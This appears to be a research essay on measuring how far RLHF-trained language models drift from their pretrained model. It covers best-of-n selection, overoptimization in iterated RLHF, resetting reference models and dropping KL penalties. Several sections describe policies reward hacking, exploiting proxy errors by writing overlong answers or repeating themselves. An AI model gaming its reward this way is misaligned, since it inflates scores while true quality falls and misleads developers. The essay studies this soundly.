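Best-of-ten adds at most 1.40 nats, far less than the divergences in many reinforcement-learning experiments. When Coste and colleagues applied best-of-n and PPO to the same models, best-of-12,500 reached about 8.4 nats by the usual formula, while a minority of PPO runs went past 150. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, saw the clearest differences between their methods of handling preference data at 50 to 200 nats. If a policy moves 150 nats from the reference, an extra 1.40 nats from before that point is less than 1% of the total.

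Gao and colleagues' comparison showed that reinforcement learning usually accomplishes much less per nat of KL than best-of-n does. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy score at first to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

A fairer comparison therefore asks where each model's responses rank among the pretrained model's responses. The following figures are invented, and assume that scores are normally distributed and that each model's scores are distributed like those of best-of-n:

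| | Reference model | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average quantile among pretrained responses | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| Equivalent n | 10 | 999 |
| Rise in average score (standard deviations) | 1.54 | 3.24 |
| KL divergence from the pretrained model (nats) | 1.40 | 150 |

The reference accounts for less than 1% of the final divergence but almost half of the rise in score. If the final policy ranked much higher, its share of that rise would be smaller, so whether the uncounted part matters depends on measurements that developers have not usually reported.

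In real supervised stages, the uncounted part could be larger or smaller than in this example. Several rounds of selection, or a heavily optimized teacher, would make it larger. Touvron and colleagues interpret the gap between the highest and the median reward among Llama 2's samples as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best ones, but imperfect imitation would make the actual gain smaller.

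Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a counting task. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same prompts and automatic checker. Filtered fine-tuning trained the model on samples that passed the checker. The reinforcement-learning method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. GRPO did better on every set of prompts, by 10.9 percentage points on one of them, even though Chaudhry searched for good fine-tuning settings in 27 runs and used an existing GRPO recipe unchanged. Filtered fine-tuning may therefore be the weaker stage even when judged by scores. Chaudhry did not run one method after the other, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about how filtering affects later reinforcement learning.

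### Whether the selection does harm

Light selection usually makes a model better. Best-of-ten selection falls well before the point where true quality usually peaks in Gao and colleagues' curves. In the two-proxy model above, selection never lowers true quality, no matter how strong it is or how closely the errors correlate. The errors only make the score rise faster than true quality.

Normally distributed noise alone can't cause an actual decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they observed to the reward model's failures on responses unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

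The argument for harm therefore has to consider both stages together. The earlier selection may improve the reference but also use up some of the range in which the proxy is reliable, so an unchanged budget would take the final policy further past the peak. This matters less when the developer trains the later reward model on the reference's own responses.

Distance alone does not cause the decline either. A policy can move far from the training data and still perform well when the proxy has fewer errors to exploit. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly used best-of-n to select responses with the current reward model, then adjusted the model to score those responses lower relative to ordinary ones while still predicting the human preference data. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection with the adjusted model raised the win rate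 against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. They then ran PPO on the adjusted reward with no KL penalty. The resulting policy moved far from the distribution of the training data but performed about as well as, or better than, policies from several established methods.

Repeated optimization from a moving reference has also worked better than the theory suggests. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which concerns image generators, argues from mathematics rather than experiments that without some tie to the initial reference, repeated updates accumulate the reward's influence and make reward hacking more likely. In the reference-reset experiments from the first section, however, the true reward rose.

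The explanation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concerns sharp peaks in the proxy. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a response that scores far above its close neighbours probably owes its score to an error in the proxy. Resetting the reference led training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the model made less difference to the score and the reward model was more accurate. In one run, where a language model judged arithmetic answers, the gradient grew as reward hacking began. But the paper does not show that flatness protects against broad errors. A general preference for long answers could produce a region that is flat and wrong, and two stages of training are likely to share this kind of error.

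### Starting from an optimized policy

Wolf and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence that prior optimization against a proxy can damage later training. They studied iterated RLHF, in which each iteration uses new preferences and a new reward model, with AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. The policy was Pythia-410m, a small open language model, after supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm demonstrations, and the gold reward model had 7 billion parameters.

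Wolf and colleagues ran four iterations of training. In each one, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better response in each pair. They then trained a proxy reward model on these choices and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. The proxy had 70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in others. They used eight random seeds for nearly every configuration and tested the policies on 2,000 instructions held out from training.

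They compared three ways to choose the policy's starting point in each new iteration:

- "From SFT" discards the optimized policy and starts again from the supervised model.
- "Take last" continues from the policy that the previous iteration produced.
- Linear interpolation towards initialization (LITI) averages the weights of the previous iteration's starting policy and its final policy.

Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust approach. Combined with a reward model trained on the preferences from all iterations so far, it gave the best gold scores at a given KL divergence. In the first iteration, gold scores collapsed to negative values beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth iteration, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept positive scores even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each iteration, although most of the improvement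 came in the first three and some overoptimization remained.

When training continued from the last policy, each iteration began at a higher KL divergence from the supervised model, because the movement from earlier iterations accumulated. The policy overoptimized again in the second iteration and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the supervised model, using preference data sampled in the same way, improved in every iteration. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs had become too uniform for further training to change them much.

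LITI improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting, and it could not recover the seeds that had overoptimized most. It did considerably better with the larger proxy reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that LITI might match or overtake restarting after more iterations, because restarting discards what the policy has learned.

These results support one part of the argument for concern. When two policies are trained for the same number of steps against equally fresh reward models, the one that has already been optimized can end up much worse. Even new preference data from the damaged policy's own outputs did not repair the damage.

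These results are much weaker evidence about supervised reference models. The starting points that failed came from thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, not from fine-tuning on selected samples, and some had already overoptimized severely. Best-of-ten fine-tuning applies far less optimization. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the penalty hardly restrained the policy, and the experiment did not test whether a carefully tuned budget would fail. The loss of entropy could also explain the poor results without any shared proxy errors.

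The comparison also does not count some optimization. Wolf and colleagues recommend restarting from the "base policy", their term for the supervised model. According to Coste and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, the demonstrations in the benchmark's underlying dataset came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The supervised model therefore imitated the output of an optimized model before the first iteration. This was true of all three starting methods, so differences between them cannot show whether it mattered.

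### Experiments that vary the supervised stage

The most direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on best-of-n samples, with a different n for each copy, and then give every copy the same reinforcement learning. A limited search of the literature found no such experiment, though one may exist. Several studies have instead varied other features of the supervised stage.

The largest study is *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, by Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025). They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT on worked solutions and then with GRPO, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. The model with the best score after SFT was often not the best after reinforcement learning. Among versions of Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. In one comparison, training for eight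 epochs on the same examples gave a better model after SFT than training for two, but a visibly worse one after reinforcement learning.

Kang and colleagues also tested different ways of selecting supervised data. They fine-tuned Mistral NeMo 12B on the shortest examples in a dataset, the longest ones or a random sample, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. The shortest examples raised scores fastest during SFT, but led to a significantly lower final score than the random sample. Kang and colleagues note that short examples resemble what the model already writes and are easier to learn. The experiment shows that selecting data for quick gains can produce a worse starting point. But they selected examples by length, not by the score that reinforcement learning later maximized, and that score came from checking answers, not from a learned reward model. The result therefore does not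 show that proxy errors accumulate.

Lost variety is a more likely cause. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a good response only if the model sometimes produces it. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) uses MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, to compare three checkpoints from supervised training. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and Pass@K is the percentage solved at least once in K attempts.

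| Amount of SFT | Training loss | Entropy per token | Pass@1 | Pass@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7 | 23.4 |
| Moderate | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| Excessive | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8 | 27.0 |

The most heavily trained checkpoint scores slightly higher than the moderately trained one on a single attempt, but it solves fewer problems over many attempts, and its entropy is nearly eight times lower. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) proposes measuring entropy before reinforcement learning begins to identify checkpoints with too little variety. Kang and colleagues found that Pass@k at a large k and the loss on held-out examples predicted the final result much better than the supervised score did.

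Work on other tasks has given mixed results. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens and started reinforcement learning after one to five epochs of SFT. The agent given one epoch of SFT began with lower rewards but learned faster and finished highest. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), by contrast, reinforcement learning worked much better once the supervised loss had fallen to about 0.16, and continuing SFT until the model had almost memorized the data neither helped nor hurt.

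Too little supervised training can encourage reward hacking. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports this in models that began reinforcement learning with no SFT or from an early SFT checkpoint. Their rewards rose while their success rates stayed low or stopped improving. The model with no SFT followed the task so poorly that almost everything it wrote scored very low, which made the updates unstable. A longer supervised stage adds to the uncounted divergence, but in this case it made the proxy safer to optimize.

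An experiment on selection strength would have to separate these effects. Researchers could fine-tune copies of a model on one response per prompt, chosen by a proxy reward model as the best of n = 1, 4, 16 or 64, keeping the number of examples and epochs the same. The n = 1 copy would show the effect of fine-tuning without selection. After identical reinforcement learning against the same proxy, a gold model would score all the policies. If the earlier selection uses up the budget, the gold score should peak at a lower counted divergence as n increases. If the peaks coincide, researchers lose little by measuring the budget from the reference and ignoring the selection. Comparing copies with similar entropy would help rule out lost variety as the explanation, and repeating the runs with a newly trained proxy would show how much the result depends on shared errors.

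This would take modest compute at the scale that Wolf and colleagues used. For each seed, four iterations of their full pipeline took about 35 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took about 18 more. Running one iteration for four values of n, with eight seeds each, would probably take less than a thousand processor-hours, plus the time to draw the samples.

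## Ways to count from the pretrained model

Even without such an experiment, developers could keep better records of the training that came before the reference model. Five practices would help, and they differ mainly in which kinds of training they can account for.

### Publishing the selection figures

The easiest practice is for developers to publish the details of each round of selection: the number of draws or the pass rate, the grader, and the model that produced the draws, with its prompt and sampling temperature. Developers already have this information, so publishing it takes almost no extra work, though they give up some secrecy.

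Suppose a developer reports three rounds of selection, each followed by fine-tuning on the kept responses. In the first, a reward model picked the best of 8 responses from the pretrained model. In the second, it picked the best of 16 from the resulting model. In the third, a checker kept every response that passed, which was 20% for each prompt. If each fine-tuned model imitates its data perfectly, the first two rounds are equivalent to at most 8 × 16 = 128 draws, so together they make no response more than 128 times as likely. The third round adds log 5, or 1.61 nats, relative to the model it filtered. The reference model is therefore at most 1.61 + log 128, or 6.46 nats, from the pretrained model.

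Adding up the three rounds' own divergences gives only 4.65 nats, which is not a safe limit. The limit also depends on the order of the rounds. If the checker had come first, it would be 5.47 nats, because a filter's divergence simply adds to that of later rounds.

The calculation fails when other writers supply some of the data. If people wrote a tenth of the examples in the last round, and their writing is 100 nats from the pretrained model's, the limit on the data rises from 6.46 to 15.8 nats, but the selection figures don't include those 100 nats. Data from a teacher model causes the same problem. A fine-tuned model that memorizes its examples can also exceed the limit, even when the pretrained model wrote every response.

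*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) shows how short such a disclosure can be. For some of the experiments, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the ranking model PairRM picked the best and the worst to form a preference pair. Fine-tuning on the best responses instead would add at most 1.20 nats of selection. That figure is measured from the instruction-tuned model, so it leaves out the several rounds of selection that model had already been through.

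Other experiments used a reference trained on the preferred response from each pair in a public dataset, then used the same pairs for preference training. The same judgments therefore shaped both the training that produced the reference and the training that started from it. Choosing one response from two adds at most 0.19 nats relative to whoever wrote the pairs, but this limit doesn't apply relative to the Pythia models trained on them.

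### Reporting two divergences, or penalizing both

A developer who still has the pretrained model can report the final policy's KL divergence from it alongside the usual KL divergence from the fine-tuned reference model. This works for fine-tuning data written by humans or a teacher model, because it compares the models directly. It requires running the pretrained model over a sample of the policy's responses, which takes little compute compared with training. Estimation error makes small differences hard to see, and the divergence from the pretrained model does not separate selection from harmless learning.

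Penalizing both divergences, with coefficients β₁ for the reference S and β₂ for the pretrained model B, goes further. With β = β₁ + β₂, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto S(y)^{\beta_1/\beta}\,B(y)^{\beta_2/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the usual solution with a blend of the two models as the reference. If S perfectly imitates best-of-ten from B and the coefficients are equal, the added penalty cancels part of that selection. The blend is then equivalent to best-of-5.5, which is 0.89 nats from the pretrained model, compared with 1.40 for S.

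The obvious objection to blending the pretrained model with the reference is that it also cancels useful learning. Suppose the pretrained model answers directly once in a thousand tries and the reference does so 99% of the time. With equal coefficients, the blend answers directly only 24% of the time, so the policy has to relearn the format from the reward. This problem disappears if the reference always answers directly, because the blend then gives no probability to anything else. The extra penalty for answering directly is then the same for every policy that training could produce from the reference, so it doesn't change the optimum.

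*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives some idea of how penalizing divergence from the pretrained model affects accuracy in practice. Its experiments applied the penalty during the supervised stage, before a reference model existed, and used the opposite direction of KL from the usual RLHF penalty. The table shows average accuracy in percent, on medical questions with LLaMA-2-7B and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B.

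| Training | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| Probability-weighted SFT with KL penalty | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

Adding the penalty to ordinary SFT removed nearly all the improvement on medical questions but made almost no difference in mathematics. The probability-weighted version did best on both with a penalty, so staying near the pretrained model did not prevent learning. None of these runs continued to reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the penalty would leave more room for it.

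### Measuring after a shared prompt

A developer can exclude much of the change in format from the count by prompting the pretrained model to answer as an assistant. In the example from the first section, format accounted for 6.9 nats and best-of-ten selection for 1.4. If a prompt raises the pretrained model's rate of direct answers from 0.1% to 90%, without changing the relative probabilities of those answers, the measured total falls from 8.3 to 1.5 nats. Reporting both totals would show roughly how much of the original total came from format.

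In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) developed context distillation, a way to build such a prompt into a model. Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations with an assistant, about 4,600 words in total. They trained a copy of the model to give the same next-token probabilities without the prompt as the original gave with it. The training text can come from a large general corpus, so the copy does not have to memorize the conversations.

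Fine-tuning a language model on a prompt has a different effect from giving it the prompt as context. When a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model expects 64 next. After fine-tuning on the same list, it does not begin by expecting 64, because it has learned that such lists are common, not that it is in the middle of one.

A context-distilled model could serve as a fixed starting point for measuring divergence, or for the second penalty. It would have the assistant's format without any selection of responses by a reward model. But choosing a prompt also introduces preferences. Askell and colleagues wrote theirs quickly, before they had any evaluations to tune it on, but they made the assistant polite, helpful and accurate throughout. Models with the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the conversations in it showed an assistant refusing to help with something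 dangerous. A count that starts from the distilled model would therefore leave out some of the movement towards what raters like.

The prompt also made small models worse at programming but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A shared prompt is therefore a poor baseline for small models. Distillation was not perfect either, since contractors preferred the prompted model to its distilled copy about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of these comparisons because those models were unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or end their turns properly.

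### Restarting from an early model

A developer can also start each round from the same early model and carry over only the data. The weights then keep no effects of previous rounds, such as memorized sentences or reduced variety, except those passed on through the data. This requires repeated training, and it helps only if little selection went into making the early model.

How much selection carries over between rounds depends on what the developer keeps. Suppose the pretrained model produces some exploit in 0.1% of its responses, and the reward model always ranks it highest. After one round of best-of-ten, the exploit appears in 1.0% of the selected responses. If each new model imitates its data perfectly, the figure rises to 9.5% after two rounds and 63% after three. A copy of the pretrained model trained on the third round's selected responses produces the exploit 63% of the time, the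 same as a model trained continuously, because those responses contain the whole effect of the selection.

Carrying over preference judgments is safer than imitating an earlier policy's responses. In the restarts that Wolf and colleagues found most robust, the new policy learned from a reward model trained on comparisons between its predecessor's responses, and never imitated the responses themselves. Earlier optimization still influenced which responses the reward model was trained on, but the KL penalty from the supervised model counted all of the new policy's movement, because all of it happened after the restart. When they instead started from a blend of earlier policies, they measured the penalty from that blend, so the count began again with each iteration.

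If the developer must reuse selected responses, they could label each one with the number of draws it was selected from, multiplied across rounds. A response from the third round in the example would be labeled 1,000, whichever model later trained on it.

### A grader that selects nothing

A developer may care less about how many nats the policy moved than about how much of the gain in score is real. To check this, the developer can keep one grader out of all selection and compare its scores with those of the graders used for selection. All the graders would need to score the pretrained model (with a shared prompt), the reference and the final policy. If the held-out grader disagrees with the others more about the reference than about the pretrained model, some overrating began before the KL count started. This works whoever wrote the supervised data.

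The gap shows only errors that the graders do not share. In the earlier model with two proxies, where quality and errors all had a standard deviation of 1, best-of-ten raises the selecting score by 2.18 units, half of which is error. A held-out grader with unrelated errors rises by 1.09, so the gap equals the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the held-out score rises by 1.63 and the gap shows only half of the error. People with different training and instructions would make a better check than a second reward model built from the same labels, but cost far more.

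Keeping the grader separate from selection is difficult because selection includes choosing checkpoints, settings and when to stop. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a long reinforcement-learning run at NVIDIA on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The team's validation set included parts of its final benchmarks, among them AIME 2024, Codeforces programming problems and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The team used falls and plateaus in the validation scores to decide when to intervene in training, so the final scores on those benchmarks are partly a result of selection. The team did not list AIME 2025 in the validation set, so it is a cleaner test.

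Evaluations with a "gold" model can have a similar weakness. Wolf and colleagues' gold reward model, which also labelled the preference data, could reveal the proxies' errors but not its own. Gorbatovski and colleagues used GPT-4 to help choose their training settings and to judge the resulting models. They acknowledge that relying on automatic evaluation is a limitation.

### References that move during training

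Several methods move the reference closer to the policy during training, which is the opposite of counting from the pretrained model. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) use a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference. At every step, they average the reference's weights with the current policy's, giving the policy a weight of 1%. They argue that a fixed supervised reference can prevent the policy from gaining enough reward. A moving average keeps the policy close to the supervised model at first and gradually lets it move further away.

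*WARP* merges several separately trained policies and averages the result with the starting weights, which moves it part of the way back. The next iteration starts from this average. On Gemma 7B, this gave higher rewards at a given KL divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also proposes an averaged reference for language-model reinforcement learning.

With this update, the reference is on average about 100 steps behind the policy. Suppose the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point grows steadily, as in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, by 0.005 per step. If the averaged weights behave like the policy from 100 steps earlier, the policy's divergence from the reference settles at about 0.25 nats. After 1,000 steps it is still 0.25 nats, but the policy is 25 nats from where it started, so the penalty has limited only how fast the policy moves.

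A hard reset copies the whole policy into the reference at once. The counted divergence drops to zero, but the policy's divergence from the pretrained model stays the same. Everything the policy has learned from the reward becomes part of the new reference, just as the selection in a supervised dataset becomes part of a fine-tuned reference.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested both kinds of update in DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. These methods often lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, which moves probability to responses outside the data. The researchers suspect that this shift is hard to reverse once the loss function has flattened, and that updating the reference restores the curvature. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with GPT-4 as judge, for models built from the pretrained Llama 3 8B.

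| Method | Fixed reference | Averaged reference | Reference replaced every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from another group's paper and copied its set-up, so differences in training details could explain part of the gap in scores. Results on Pythia models were less consistent. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained by DPO with an averaged reference, for example, lost more dialogue comparisons to ordinary DPO than it won.

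Their result is much easier to interpret because they measured divergence from the original supervised model, even though the reference moved. The new methods ended farther from that model than the old ones, but had better quality at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. Moving the reference therefore did more than allow greater divergence, at least according to GPT-4. Measuring from the pretrained model would also have included the supervised stage.

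Researchers usually reset the reference model in long reinforcement-learning runs because progress stops. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard training on checkable tasks stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty outweighs the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a similar reason for updating its reference periodically: over thousands of steps the policy can move far from its first reference, and an update gives it room to explore while keeping training stable.

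The NVIDIA team reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Scores on Codeforces problems fell sharply when the first run continued without a reset, while performance kept improving after a reset. Over the whole project, average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's stored state, and the team often changed the data, the reward or the number of samples between runs, so the experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from the new reference.

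Their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, so even a count from the first reference would leave out DeepSeek-R1's own reinforcement learning. In the third stage of the run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The automatic checks had not discouraged this, so the team added a penalty for responses that did not end properly. If any of this habit remained, later resets would have made it part of the reference.

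### Training with no KL term

Since k rounds with resets ideally amount to dividing β by k, very frequent resets approach training with no KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0 the objective no longer refers to the base model, which makes it easier for the policy to forget earlier abilities. With a pass-or-fail reward, a policy that always passes is then optimal whether it is 2 nats or 200 nats from the pretrained model.

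*DAPO*, among others, defends the practice because reasoning models are expected to move far from their starting point anyway. In preference training, the practice also saves memory. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a reference model doubles the memory required, and that one variant, CPO, removes it. It also cites evidence that models can degenerate without the constraint a reference model provides.

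*Scaling Up RL* replies that arguments for removing the KL penalty often concern pretrained models without supervised fine-tuning. The NVIDIA team started from a model that could already reason coherently and found that even a coefficient of 0.0001 helped. Without the penalty or another remedy, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed early in training. In the paper's objective, 100 nats of KL would subtract only 0.01 at this coefficient, while a response one standard deviation better than others to the same prompt adds 1. The team reports that the penalty could still come to dominate training, which is surprising given its size. Their KL estimator can produce very large values when a few sampled responses are much more likely under the reference model than under the model being trained, so some of the sudden rises in KL may have been estimation errors.

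A developer who removes the penalty can still measure the divergence by saving the pretrained model and using it to score a few thousand of the policy's responses every few hundred steps. The developer can publish the resulting curve, which would continue unbroken through every reset of the reference.
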